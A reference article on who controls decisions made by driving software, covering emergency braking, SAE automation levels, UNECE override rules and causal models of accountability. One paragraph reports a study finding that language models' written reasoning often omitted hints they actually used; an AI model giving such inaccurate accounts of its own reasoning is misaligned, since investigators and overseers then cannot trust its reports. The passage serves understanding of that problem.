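# Decision sovereignty in AI-based automatisms: who controls the decisions that software makes in cars and automated driving

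## What does it mean to keep control over a decision that software makes?

Software in today's cars brakes, steers and limits speed, and in driverless vehicles it does all the driving. Decision sovereignty concerns who has effective authority over what the software does. That could be the driver, a worker who assists the car remotely, the company that runs the fleet, the manufacturer, one of its suppliers, or the state. The question involves engineering, ethics and law, and the answer can differ between functions of the same car.

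Automatic emergency braking is a simple example. A woman is driving through a town at 50 km/h when the van ahead of her stops short. Camera and radar register the shrinking gap, and the software computes the time left before a collision and applies the brakes before she moves her foot. She chose her speed and her distance from the van, and depending on the car she may be able to cancel the braking. Years earlier, the manufacturer's engineers had decided how little time must remain before the software brakes, and how hard it brakes. A regulator had set the performance the system must achieve before the model could go on sale. The driver, the engineers and the regulator all influenced the outcome, but none of them decided to brake at that moment.

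### Systems, automatisms and decisions

The driver, the engineers, the regulator and the brake form a socio-technical system, in which people, organisations, rules and machines produce an outcome together. The idea comes from research on work. Hofmann, Hartmann and Shajek (2023), in *Digitale Souveränität in soziotechnischen Systemen*, distinguish two traditions. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute treated a workplace as a social part and a technical part, and wanted designers to plan both together. Work psychologists in Zurich later split the social part into the human being and the organisation. The Zurich version suits cars better, because an analysis that distinguishes only "human" and "machine" treats the threshold that the engineers chose as part of the machine and leaves out the engineers.

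The emergency brake is also an automatism, a part of a process that software carries out once its conditions hold, without a new human choice. The braking program does not deliberate, but it still makes decisions under the definition in *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026), which does not require a mind. A decision point is a triple d = (X, I, J), where X is the set of options, I is the information available at the time, and J is the criterion that scores each option under the conditions at hand. A decision selects one option x from X, given some information i from I. A decider is any map δ: I → X, so people, fixed rules and neural networks all qualify. For the brake, X might contain "do nothing", "warn", "brake lightly" and "brake fully". I is the stream of sensor readings, J rewards avoided collisions and penalises needless stops, and δ is the braking program.

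Tan writes about computer systems such as caches and schedulers, but much of the scheme also applies to cars. Some decisions dominate others, meaning that they fix the options, information or criterion available to the decisions below them. Tan orders them from top to bottom as purpose, design, implementation, policy and runtime. For an automatic brake, the purpose decision is whether to prevent collisions or only soften them, and the design decision is whether the car has radar as well as a camera. The implementation is the program that estimates the time to collision, the policy is the threshold in that program, and the runtime decision is whether to brake now. Tan adds that the stakes of a single decision grow towards the top of this order, while frequency grows towards the bottom. A bad runtime decision does almost no harm in a cache but can kill someone in a car, so the claim about stakes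 fits brakes less well.

For driving, the more useful part of Tan's paper is its distinction between occupancy (who or what executes a decision) and revision authority (who may change the decider). The braking program occupies the decision to brake, but the power to change its threshold belongs to someone at the manufacturer. Knowing that software executes a decision is therefore very little help in working out who is in charge of it.

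### Where the term comes from

"Decision sovereignty" seems to be a rare expression, and it has no agreed meaning. Several older ideas stand behind it.

The word "automatism" has a history in German cultural research. A doctoral research group at Paderborn University studied *Automatismen* from 2008 to 2017, and *Zersetzung* (Eke and Hohlweck, 2019) gives its definition as techniques, routines and practices that lie outside consciousness, intention or planning and still help structures to form and harden. An emergency brake does not fit this definition well, because engineers planned it in detail. But Eke and Hohlweck also write that when people build a sequence of actions into programs or hardware, users no longer have to deal with the complexity but see less of what is going on. The driver of the braking car is in this position, probably without noticing.

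In the same volume, *Verteilte Entscheidung* (Conradi, 2018) examines who is responsible when many people have contributed to an outcome that perhaps none of them wanted. Conradi finds it unsatisfying, and possibly wrong, to answer that nobody can be guilty of an automatism. English law has a plea of that name for people who acted without conscious control, such as a diabetic with dangerously low blood sugar. Conradi objects that automatisms repeat. A freak event may excuse those involved, but when a process runs the same way each time, we can ask who let it run. The argument applies more strongly to software, which engineers can test thousands of times before a customer drives the car.

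Distelmeyer (2021) argues in *Fahren und kontrollieren* that "autonomous", in debates about cars, means independent of human activity and human responsibility, or simply non-human, rather than independent in general. Using Tesla as the example, Distelmeyer describes control in partly automated cars as a loop in which control by people and control by computers feed into each other through the pedals, steering wheel and touchscreen. On this account, it makes little sense to look for a single point of control.

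Research on work adds the concept of digital sovereignty, which Hofmann and colleagues define as the opportunity and the ability of people or organisations to use digital technology for their own ends. They treat control as its core and, following the psychologist Rainer Oesterreich, divide control into efficiency and divergence. Efficiency is the probability of reaching a given goal with a given action. Divergence is the availability of several ways to several goals. A driver whose only remedy is a brake pedal that always works has high efficiency and low divergence, while a driver with twenty menu settings of uncertain effect has low efficiency and high divergence. Hofmann and colleagues add transparency as a precondition and apply all three to the human, the technology and the organisation, which gives a grid of nine design goals. One goal is that users can intervene in the technology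 at a level they choose. Another is that the organisation makes clear which tasks a person has and what that person may decide. They tried the grid in a workshop with 50 participants on three industrial cases, one of them from the car industry. The workshop concerned employees, and drivers differ from them in an important way because no organisation trains drivers or assigns them a defined job.

Both of these literatures treat sovereignty as something close to power, but Roberts (2024), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that it requires authority, which is legitimate control. Roberts takes the definition of control from the philosopher Luciano Floridi: roughly, the ability to influence a thing and to check and correct deviations from that influence. Legitimacy can come from input, as when affected people help make a rule or can hold its makers to account, or from output, when the arrangement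 serves public needs well. Large technology companies have a great deal of control over artificial intelligence but weak input legitimacy and doubtful output legitimacy, so Roberts calls them only "quasi-sovereigns". During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Apple and Google built the interface on which contact-tracing apps for their phones depended, and its design kept health authorities from building central databases of infections. Britain and Germany accepted those terms after their own attempts ran into difficulty, while France refused and built a separate app.

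*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) defines decision sovereignty as the capacity of a state or an authorised military institution to keep authoritative control over six elements of a decision process that AI supports. The paper followed a public dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over the limits that the company placed on military use of its models. The driving counterparts in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

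| Element | Control over | A counterpart in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | which kinds of output may inform which actions | whether a camera's reading of a speed sign may slow the car or only sound a warning |
| Routing | how tasks pass between models, fallbacks and human reviewers | when the car refers a blocked road to a distant worker |
| Version | replacement, rollback and timing of upgrades | which software release the car runs |
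| Constraint | refusals, thresholds for escalation and limits of use | the weather in which a function will switch on |
| Audit | logs, origin of data and records for review | who can read the data after a crash |
| Action | final approval before a recommendation takes effect | who must confirm a lane change before the car makes it |

Wei and Shu mainly argue that keeping a human in the loop is not enough for sovereignty. A soldier may approve every recommendation and still have little sovereignty if an outside supplier fixed the options, the model's behaviour and the limits of use. Conversely, they argue, a state can rely heavily on bought-in models and keep its sovereignty, provided that it owns the layer that governs them. Wei and Shu report no experiments and promote a system architecture whose inner workings they keep secret, so the paper does not show that the six elements are the right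 ones or that the architecture secures them. They also grant sovereignty only to states and their armed forces, whereas many more parties have a claim to control a car's decisions.

### A working definition

For driving, it is useful to define decision sovereignty more briefly and generally, as the degree to which a party can set the limits of a class of decisions, intervene in single decisions, revise the rule behind them and review the decisions afterwards. This definition is this reference's own synthesis of the work just described, and none of the cited authors has proposed it in this form.

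The definition includes four powers, and in the braking case different parties hold them. The regulator and the manufacturer set limits when they fix the speeds at which the brake must work and the force it may use. The driver intervenes if she cancels the braking or brakes harder. The manufacturer revises the decision rule when it changes the threshold, perhaps in a software update long after the sale. Anyone who can read the car's stored data can review the decision, and that may be an investigator, an insurer or only the manufacturer. A driver who can intervene but not revise has some sovereignty over the brake, as does a manufacturer that can revise but cannot stop a particular braking as it happens.

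Revising is Tan's revision authority, and here it includes version control. The other three powers draw on Wei and Shu. Setting limits combines their policy and constraint elements, reviewing corresponds to their audit element, and intervening broadens their final approval, since a driver usually corrects a manoeuvre that has already begun and seldom approves one in advance. The definition doesn't treat routing as a separate power, which is a loss because much in driverless vehicles depends on which cases reach a human at all. It also offers no formula for combining the four powers into one score. Any formula would be hard to defend, because the value of being able to brake, compared with being able to rewrite the braking rule, depends on whether the danger is one van or a fault in every car of the model.

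This definition describes who has power and leaves out who ought to have it. The omission is deliberate, though Roberts would probably object to it. If the definition included legitimacy, a manufacturer that could change the behaviour of a million cars without anyone's consent would count as having little sovereignty over them, which would hide the power an observer would want to find. It seems better to establish first who has the four powers, and then compare that with who is supposed to have them.

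### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Much confusion about automated driving comes from using authority, ability, control and responsibility interchangeably. Authority is what a party is allowed to do. Ability is what it has the skill, means and time to do. Control is what it actually does to keep events on the course it wants. Responsibility is the duty it has beforehand and the blame or liability it may face afterwards.

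Authority, ability, control and responsibility do not always go together. A driver who has fainted still has the authority to steer, but no ability or control, and few people would blame him for what follows. A driving instructor riding as a passenger in a driverless taxi has the ability to drive it, but no authority, control or responsibility. A newly appointed safety manager may have to answer for a crash traced to software her predecessor approved, so she has responsibility without the other three. A small child who pulls at the steering wheel changes the car's path without permission, skill or blame. Most engineers would hesitate to call this control, since the child cannot hold a course. Control therefore seems to need at least some ability, but it does not need authority, since a car thief can control a car he has no right to drive.

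The conference paper *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) calls for consistency between ability (which it calls capability), authority, control and responsibility. As a rule of thumb, people should not be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they can handle. Designers sometimes break this rule knowingly. In the European research project HAVEit, engineers built a highly automated car that could take over in an emergency, when a human would react too late. The driver kept the authority to take back control, although she lacked the ability to use it well at that moment. The engineers accepted this mismatch because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

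That legal requirement reflects an old principle of human-centred automation, that the human must have final authority over the machine. The engineers Inagaki and Sheridan dispute that this principle holds everywhere. They argue that human capabilities are limited and that authority is tied to responsibility, so whether the human should have the last word depends on the situation. Their argument concerns only one of the four powers, intervening. Someone can accept that software should brake when a driver has no time to, and still insist that people decide when it may do so and whether the rule needs changing. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate the same four concepts to autonomy, accountability and meaningful human control, a standard central to much of the debate about moral responsibility.

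### Who drives, who watches and who is the fallback

The usual terms for dividing the driving itself between human and system come from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes vehicle standards. Its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels depend on the roles that the design gives the human and the system, not on what they actually do. In SAE's example, a driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which regulates the car's speed, and then stops watching the road. She still has the role of driver, even though she is neglecting it. A level applies to the function in use rather than to the car, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 on the exit ramp.

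| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | the human | the human | the human |
| 1, driver assistance | the human, while the system either steers or regulates speed | the human | the human |
| 2, partial automation | the system steers and regulates speed under supervision | the human | the human |
| 3, conditional automation | the system | the system | the human, on request |
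| 4, high automation | the system | the system | the system |
| 5, full automation | the system, without restriction to particular conditions | the system | the system |

Functions at Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed them. Suppose a car using a motorway function approaches thick fog, which is outside the function's domain. At Level 3, the function issues a takeover request, a signal for the human to resume driving within a limited time. At Level 4, the designers may not count on anyone to respond, so the system itself must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, usually a stop, for when the vehicle cannot continue its trip safely. Defining the domain is one of the clearest cases of setting limits, and in practice the manufacturer defines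 much of it.

According to *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021), the system assists the driver at Levels 1 and 2, the driver assists the system at Level 3, and the driver becomes a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. Even then, the passenger keeps strategic choices such as the destination, which no level of automation covers. The paper assigns humans full responsibility at Levels 1 and 2, shared responsibility at Level 3, and none at Levels 4 and 5. This allocation is a proposal for clarifying roles, and courts and legislators need not follow it.

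Level 3 attracts the most criticism. Fernández Llorca calls it a confusing step that may be necessary but is not desirable, and lists questions the standard left open: what a safe transition between levels requires, what should happen when the human does not respond to a request, and what counts as an acceptable minimal risk condition. In an editorial, Flemisch, Abbink and Itoh report that Inagaki and Sheridan see risks for drivers and manufacturers in how the standard defines the level. These criticisms concern earlier editions. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), that year's revision, released jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. The 2021 edition appears to be the current one, since SAE's page for the standard still gave April 2021 as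 the revision date in March 2026. An SAE retrospective, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes how the standard began as a common technical vocabulary and came to take more account of human roles.

SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) groups Levels 1 and 2 as "Driver Support Systems" and Levels 3 to 5 as "Automated Driving Systems". Below, "driver assistance" means Levels 1 and 2, which cover all automation that a human must supervise at all times, and an "automated driving system" is one at Level 3 or above. Readers who know only the SAE names can misread German documents. Distelmeyer points out that in 2018 the research service of the German parliament called its fourth stage "fully automated", a label that SAE reserves for Level 5. At that fourth stage, the car may still prompt a human to take over.

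SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking, the example from the beginning, from its levels because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A Level 0 car may therefore contain an automatism that brakes against its driver's wishes. The levels also do not cover who may change the software. One Level 2 car may need its owner's consent before its steering software changes, while another may update overnight without that consent.

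## Which decisions does the software take, and when can the driver overrule it?

The software turns camera images into actions such as braking through a chain of calculations, which engineers usually divide into sensing, prediction, planning and control. It repeats the whole chain many times a second. People influence every stage beforehand, but the driver mostly acts on the last one, control, by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel.

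### From sensor to brake

Radar measures distance and closing speed, and a camera helps tell a van from a bridge. Both make mistakes, so the software works with probabilities. A common technique, the Bayesian filter, takes the estimate from a moment ago, projects it to the present and corrects it with the newest reading. Suppose the estimate gives a 20% chance that a stationary van blocks the lane, and the radar now reports an object. If this radar detects 90% of real vans and gives a false report 5% of the time when the lane is clear, the chance rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%. A second report, if its errors are independent of those in the first, raises it to 99%. Someone at the manufacturer or a supplier had to decide whether 82% is enough for the software to brake, or whether it should wait for the second report while the car moves closer.

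Prediction extends the estimate a few seconds into the future. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, and the software assigns a probability to each. Planning then compares possible paths for the car, often using a cost function, which multiplies each drawback of a path by a weight and adds up the results.

A car behind a cyclist can overtake now or wait ten seconds, and its software picks the option with the lower total penalty. In this invented example, overtaking has a risk score of 2, waiting has a risk score of 0.5, and each second of delay adds 1 to the penalty. If the weight on risk is 10, the penalty is 20 for overtaking and 5 + 10 = 15 for waiting, so the car waits. If an engineer lowers the weight to 5, the penalty is 10 for overtaking and 12.5 for waiting, so the car overtakes. Real planners work on the same principle. The engineer's choice of weight determines whether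 the car overtakes, even though the engineer made no decision about this particular cyclist.

| Stage | What the software computes | What people chose beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | which objects are nearby, and how certain that is | the sensors, the training images, the probability at which an object counts as real |
| Prediction | where other road users may go | the recorded traffic behind the forecasts, and how many seconds to look ahead |
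| Planning | which path and speed cost least | the weights on risk, delay and comfort, and the limits on acceleration |
| Control | the steering angle and brake pressure that follow the path | the greatest force, how fast it may build up, and how hard a driver must push to prevail |

### Written rules and learned policies

In a planner built from explicit rules, an engineer can change how the car overtakes by adjusting a weight, but many newer systems contain no such number. Their developers train a neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path for the car, an approach called end-to-end learning. In its simplest form, imitation learning, they collect recordings of human driving, each consisting of an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that the human took. They then adjust the network's parameters θ to minimize the total error Σ L(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ), where π_θ is the driving policy, the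 function from observations to actions, and L measures how far its action is from the human's. Developers shape the policy by choosing the recordings. If they leave out drivers who pass cyclists closely, the policy will tend to keep a wider gap, although no line of the program specifies one.

Tesla has described its supervised driving software as end-to-end since version 12 in 2024, and it released version 14 in October 2025. In January 2026, Nvidia presented software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs a learned end-to-end system alongside a conventional one that serves as a safety check. This design keeps some limits in a form that engineers can read and edit, but someone must also write a rule for what happens when the two systems disagree.

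Learned driving policies are harder to revise precisely. Developers correct them by changing the data or the rewards and training again, and a correction for one junction may alter the behaviour at another. Learning has also started to affect type approval, in which an authority tests a representative car before the model goes on sale. The test is weak evidence if the car might behave differently the next time. Regulation 171 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where states agree on vehicle standards, sets the international rules for supervised driver assistance. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules, an April 2026 proposal to amend the regulation includes clarifications on testing and on the repeatability of algorithms that are not rule-based.

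Some learned systems also explain their decisions in words. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia model that writes a short explanation of what it is about to do and generates a path to go with it. During training, the researchers rewarded the model when the explanation and path agreed. Agreement is useful, but it does not show that the explanation reflects the computation behind the path. Similarly, a driver who brakes out of habit may afterwards mention a pedestrian, a reason that fits her action but did not cause it. A better test would be to remove a pedestrian mentioned in the model's explanation, or alter the explanation itself, and observe whether the path changes as the explanation implies.

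Evidence from language models gives little reason to trust a model's account of its own decisions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints to the answer into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the model used it, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. These were text models answering quiz questions, so the percentages may not apply to driving. Still, no developer seems to have shown that a driving model's stated reasons match how it made its decisions, and crash investigators should treat them as a clue to check against the sensor data.

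### The last 0.77 seconds

The automatic brake has so little time that the driver can hardly take part. The woman behind the van is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and the van has stopped. At a deceleration of 9 m/s², which good tyres can manage on a dry road, her car needs

d = v² / 2a = 13.9² / 18 = 10.7 m

to stop. At her present speed she would cover that distance in v / 2a = 0.77 s. If full braking starts any later than 0.77 s before impact, it can only soften the crash.

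The driver needs about a second to react to something unexpected, and longer if she is distracted. The car travels 13.9 m in that second, so she must notice the danger at least 24.6 m from the van to avoid hitting it. Between 24.6 m and 10.7 m, only the software can still prevent the collision. If it intervenes only at the last moment, she cannot confirm, correct or replace its decision, which engineers effectively made at design time when they set the threshold for intervening.

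Cancelling a mistaken braking is almost as difficult. Suppose the radar mistakes a manhole cover for a van and the car brakes at full force on an empty road. The driver is allowed to override the braking at any time, but if she takes one second to understand the mistake and press the accelerator, the car has already slowed from 50 km/h to about 18 km/h.

Engineers could make the software brake earlier, for instance at the threshold in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), whose definition of an imminent collision risk covers any collision that braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid. At 50 km/h, a car reaches that threshold 1.39 s before impact. But earlier braking also means more interventions in situations that would have ended harmlessly because the vehicle ahead was about to turn off or the driver was about to steer around it. At higher speeds, a skilled driver may still be able to steer clear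 when it is too late to brake, and software that calculates only braking does not account for this. At 100 km/h, the last moment to brake is 1.54 s before impact, whereas moving 2 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 7 m/s² takes only about 0.76 s.

Harmless close approaches far outnumber emergencies. If one in 10,000 close approaches would end in a crash, software that brakes in 99% of emergencies and 1% of harmless cases would brake about 101 times in those 10,000 approaches. About 100 of those stops would be unnecessary, and each unnecessary stop exposes the car to a collision from behind.

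Braking is the better choice when pH > (1 − p)F, where p is the probability of a crash, H is the harm it would do and F is the harm of a false stop. This is equivalent to p > F / (F + H), so if a crash would do 99 times as much harm as a false stop, the software should brake as soon as p exceeds 1%. Whoever estimates H and F therefore decides how many false stops drivers must put up with for each crash prevented.

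Drivers can respond to false stops by switching off emergency braking. Under the UN rules for buses and trucks, in the version on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, false braking should not be so common that it encourages them to do so. The problem is still open for cars. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* includes a French paper from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention. Some drivers may also switch off emergency braking by accident, because in some cars it turns off along with stability control. A 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* would require at least two deliberate actions before that can happen.

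### Does the car make its own decisions?

In media theory, choices like the one to brake are microdecisions. A machine makes these choices between options too quickly, and in too great a number, for anyone to notice or take part. Microdecisions are the smallest of three scales of decision. Mesodecisions are those that individuals make in particular situations, such as a driver changing lane. Macrodecisions are the rules that legislators, companies and programmers settle over months or years, such as whether a pedestrian's safety outranks a passenger's.

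According to the theory of microdecisions, a car has no direct access to its surroundings and relies on a probabilistic model. Any probability short of certainty leaves room for an alternative, so the model contains several possible worlds, and the car adapts to traffic by choosing among them. Timing also matters, because an algorithm gives the same result whether it runs for a microsecond or an hour, but a braking command that arrives an hour late is useless. Proponents conclude that an account of the algorithm alone is incomplete, and that a microdecision is more than the execution of what people had already decided. In their view, the car has a sort of sovereignty without intention, while the people who make the macrodecisions remain responsible.

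In September 2016, Tesla released a software update that used radar echoes passing beneath the car in front to detect the vehicle ahead of that one. Two months later, a Tesla's dashboard camera filmed two other cars colliding on a Dutch motorway. In the video, the Tesla sounds a warning and begins to slow before anything unusual is visible. Its driver could not have decided to brake at that moment, however fast his reactions, because he could not see the reason for it.

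The case supports the claim that microdecisions exclude the driver, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they go beyond what people decided beforehand. If the new radar processing caused the braking, as proponents assume, Tesla's engineers had changed the outcome two months earlier without altering the hardware. Proponents accept that the same readings in the same software release would have produced the same braking. But they seem to treat uncertainty about the world as if it left the software's decision open. If the software estimates a 3% chance of collision and the threshold for braking is 1%, it will brake, even though a collision is uncertain.

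The argument is stronger for learned policies. Developers may never have considered a situation that arises on the road, and could not have predicted the policy's response by reading the program, so in that sense they did not decide it in advance. But they chose the training data, tested the result and released it, and they can withdraw it. The car has none of the four powers in its own right. It does not set its own limits, revise its own rule or call anyone to account, and it intervenes only as its developers arranged. "Microdecision" is a good term for a choice that nobody can take part in while it happens, but making such choices is a poor reason to call the car sovereign.

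### Sharing control and trading it

When there is more time, designers can involve the driver through shared or traded control, a distinction the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew in 1978. In shared control, human and computer work on the same task at the same time, while in traded control they work on it at different times. A lane-centring function that applies a gentle torque to the steering wheel while the driver holds it shares control, because she can feel the torque and yield to it or resist it. Adaptive cruise control is traded control, because the driver hands over control of the speed and later takes it back. Emergency braking is also traded control, but the software takes over without the driver handing over control. One car may use all three functions on a single trip.

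Advocates of sharing control through the steering wheel argue that it keeps the driver involved, so she can catch an error as it develops. Critics reply that it improves little on manual driving and that trading control is more promising for road safety. The better choice probably depends on the road. Trading works well on a simple road, where the software can manage alone. In moderately complex traffic the software makes more mistakes, so it is more useful for the driver to have her hands on the wheel.

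Either way, the designers need a rule for conflicting commands. In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues call resolving these conflicts arbitration and describe it as a fast negotiation rather than a switch that simply favours one side. They implemented it for a driving simulator at RWTH Aachen University. The driver and the automation each assess the situation and form a plan. A separate program identifies the manoeuvre with the most combined support, and the automation then calculates a detailed path for it.

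They illustrate the need for this with a junction where the driver wants to turn one way and the automation the other. Both turns are acceptable, but going straight ahead is not. Averaging the two steering commands works tolerably well within a lane, where they differ by a few degrees, but at this junction it would take the car off the road, so the arbitrator has to choose left or right.

How much the driver and the automation can negotiate depends on the time available. If the automation detects the end of a traffic jam around a bend, it can alert the driver early, and the two may reach the same plan without conflict. If the car is closing fast on a stopping vehicle, the arbitrator triggers emergency braking, or an evasive manoeuvre if the next lane is free. If the driver sees the stopping car but the cruise control does not respond, she must be able to intervene at once.

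Altendorf and colleagues conclude that the arbitrator needs the ability and the authority to make the final decision. That is sensible engineering, but it gives the arbitrator's designers a great deal of power. Their system takes account of the driver's preferences, such as aversion to risk, when it assesses possible manoeuvres. The designers still decide what those preferences may influence, how much support each side's plan receives and when the negotiation ends.

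### What the rules let a driver override

The law limits designers' choices differently for each function. UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars, Regulation 171 covers supervised driver assistance, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorway-type roads. The European Union also requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with the limit and either warns the driver or reduces power.

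| Function | How the driver prevails | Where her power ends | At the next start of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | a conscious action, such as steering or flooring the accelerator | she may react too late for it to matter | on |
| Intelligent speed assistance | pressing the accelerator further, or ignoring the warning | she cannot switch it off for good | on |
| Supervised driver assistance | braking or accelerating harder than the system, or steering | if she stays inattentive, the car brings itself to a stop | off until she activates it |
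| Automated lane keeping | braking harder than the system, or steering firmly enough | the software may suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision | off until she activates it |

The introduction to UNECE's Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking, states that the driver can take control "at any time through a conscious action". The rule leaves engineers to decide which movements count as conscious. If a slight turn of the wheel is enough, a startled driver may cancel braking that would have saved her, but if only a violent turn counts, she may be unable to stop the car from braking by mistake.

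Under Regulation 171, when the driver brakes harder than the assistance system, its speed control ends and may not resume until she takes a separate action. When she accelerates harder, she overrides the system, which then returns to its previous maximum speed. Her steering also overrides the system's, and this may not require more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight. The system may not suppress the car's emergency braking, but the driver can override that braking.

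Under Regulation 171, the driver can temporarily override the system's response to a speed limit but cannot change the rule it follows. If the system detects a limit below its current maximum speed, it must lower the maximum automatically. The driver may press the accelerator to go faster for the moment, but manufacturers may not offer her a setting that always adds, say, 10 km/h to the limit. EU speed assistance gives her similar control. It may not prevent her from exceeding the limit, and she can switch it off, but it is active again the next time she starts the car.

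The driver's control also depends on what the software does when she does not respond. UNECE's 2024 text lets the system propose a lane change, which it carries out only if she confirms. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car announces what it will do, where possible at least three seconds ahead, and proceeds unless she intervenes, so her silence counts as consent. The 2024 text mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left their detailed requirements blank. States later removed the references because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, nobody had yet proposed approving such manoeuvres.

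In January 2026, however, delegates endorsed draft rules that would let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, on motorways with her hands off the wheel or on any type of road with her hands on it. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, considers the technology risky (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). Norway's representative also had reservations, saying that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to an automated driving system, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. The working party sent the draft on for a vote in June 2026. Under the draft, the driver would keep her right to intervene at any moment, but she would have to use it to prevent a manoeuvre that could not begin without her confirmation under the older rules.

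When automated lane keeping is active under Regulation 157, the driver can normally override it by steering with enough force or braking harder than the system. But Regulation 157, unlike Regulation 171, allows the software to reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input would create an imminent collision risk. This could save the life of a driver who wakes with a start and steers towards a truck in the next lane. It also means that, in the worst case, the software's assessment of the danger prevails over the driver's.

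### Three causal diagrams

The phrase "the driver can override" covers several different arrangements, and equations help to separate them. Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, written with Alexander Pretschner, uses structural causal models for this purpose. Such a model lists variables and gives, for each, an equation that fixes its value from the values of others. The example is based on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and every variable is either true or false:

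- D: the safety driver tries to change the car's path.
- U: Uber, which developed the driving software, influences the software or the emergency brake.
- S: the software tries to change the path.
- V: Volvo, which built the car, has enabled its emergency brake.
- E: the emergency brake tries to change the path.
- T: the car makes an evasive manoeuvre.
- P: the car hits the pedestrian.

In all three diagrams P = ¬T, so the car hits the pedestrian unless it evades. The emergency brake follows V while U is false and is off when U is true. The designs differ in where the driver's input enters (∨ means "or").

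| Design | Software | Evasive manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| The human can always take over | S = U | T = S ∨ E ∨ D |
| The machine can override the human | S = U ∨ D | T = S ∨ E |
| The human has no influence | S = U | T = S ∨ E |

Suppose nobody acts, so U, V and D are all false. Then T is false and the car hits the pedestrian. To test whether the driver was a cause, we change D to true and keep U and V false. In the takeover design, T becomes true and the pedestrian is safe, so the driver's inaction was a cause of the crash. In the design without human influence, the car still hits the pedestrian, so the driver's inaction was not a cause. Kacianka treats causation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, so the driver may be accountable in the takeover design but cannot be in the design without human influence.

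The equations fit the middle design badly. With S = U ∨ D, the car evades whenever the driver wants it to, exactly as in the takeover design. Her command passes through the software, which never refuses it. Kacianka acknowledges that the model would need another relation if one party could pre-empt the other. A variable A, true when the software lets her command through, could express this relation, giving S = U ∨ (D ∧ A), where ∧ means "and". The driver can take over at will if A is always true and has no influence if A is always false. Under the suppression clause of Regulation 157, A is true in some situations and false in others, and the people who write the software decide which.

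The model also uses a single variable, U, for all of Uber's influence. When U is true, the emergency brake is off but the software evades the pedestrian, who survives. The model therefore cannot reproduce the Arizona crash, in which Uber had disabled the emergency brake and its own software failed to respond. Separate variables for Uber's two choices would fix this.

Because "or" connects the inputs, any party can add an evasive manoeuvre but none can cancel one. This further limit matters for every car with automatic braking, since a driver who floors the accelerator during a false braking is cancelling a manoeuvre. If K stands for that action, an emergency brake under Regulation 152 looks more like T = D ∨ (E ∧ ¬K). The driver can brake by herself, and she can veto the software's braking. The suppression clause instead gives the software a veto over her. Two cars that both "allow override"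 may therefore differ in who can add a manoeuvre and who can stop one.

Machines have overruled drivers in this way for decades. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, points to anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control, which take over authority for braking when the car becomes unstable. Anti-lock brakes release a wheel that is about to lock, even if the driver is stamping on the pedal. Few people regard this as a loss of control. Altendorf and colleagues note that drivers once had to pump the pedal themselves, and that driving schools now teach them to press it fully. The system takes over a small task that it does better than the driver, to carry out her evident wish to stop and steer. An automated overtaking manoeuvre that she has not asked for is much harder to justify on those grounds.

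### Hazards of divided control

Car makers have traditionally relied on the driver as a safety measure. When engineers assess a possible fault, they consider how badly it could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation occurs and how likely people are to avoid the harm, which they call controllability. If controllability is high, the part may need less stringent safeguards. For example, an engineer assessing a lane-centring function that fails on a bend could assume that the driver would promptly correct the steering.

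Monkhouse's thesis argues that more automation undermines this reasoning because it changes the types and causes of hazards and the way people interact with the car. A driver who has only supervised for an hour is less dependable at correcting a problem than one who has been steering. Regulation 171 nevertheless still requires controllability. The driver must be able to manage the system's actions, including those that result from failures, with allowance for reaction time, so the requirement is sound only if the assumed reaction time is realistic. Manufacturers may meet it by limiting the steering force or monitoring the driver's attention.

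Divided control also makes the analysis larger, because engineers have to examine the software, the driver and the exchanges between them as one system, and repeat the work for each division of tasks. Monkhouse adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts. For each command, engineers consider what would happen if it were missing, were given when it was dangerous, came at the wrong time, ended too soon or lasted too long.

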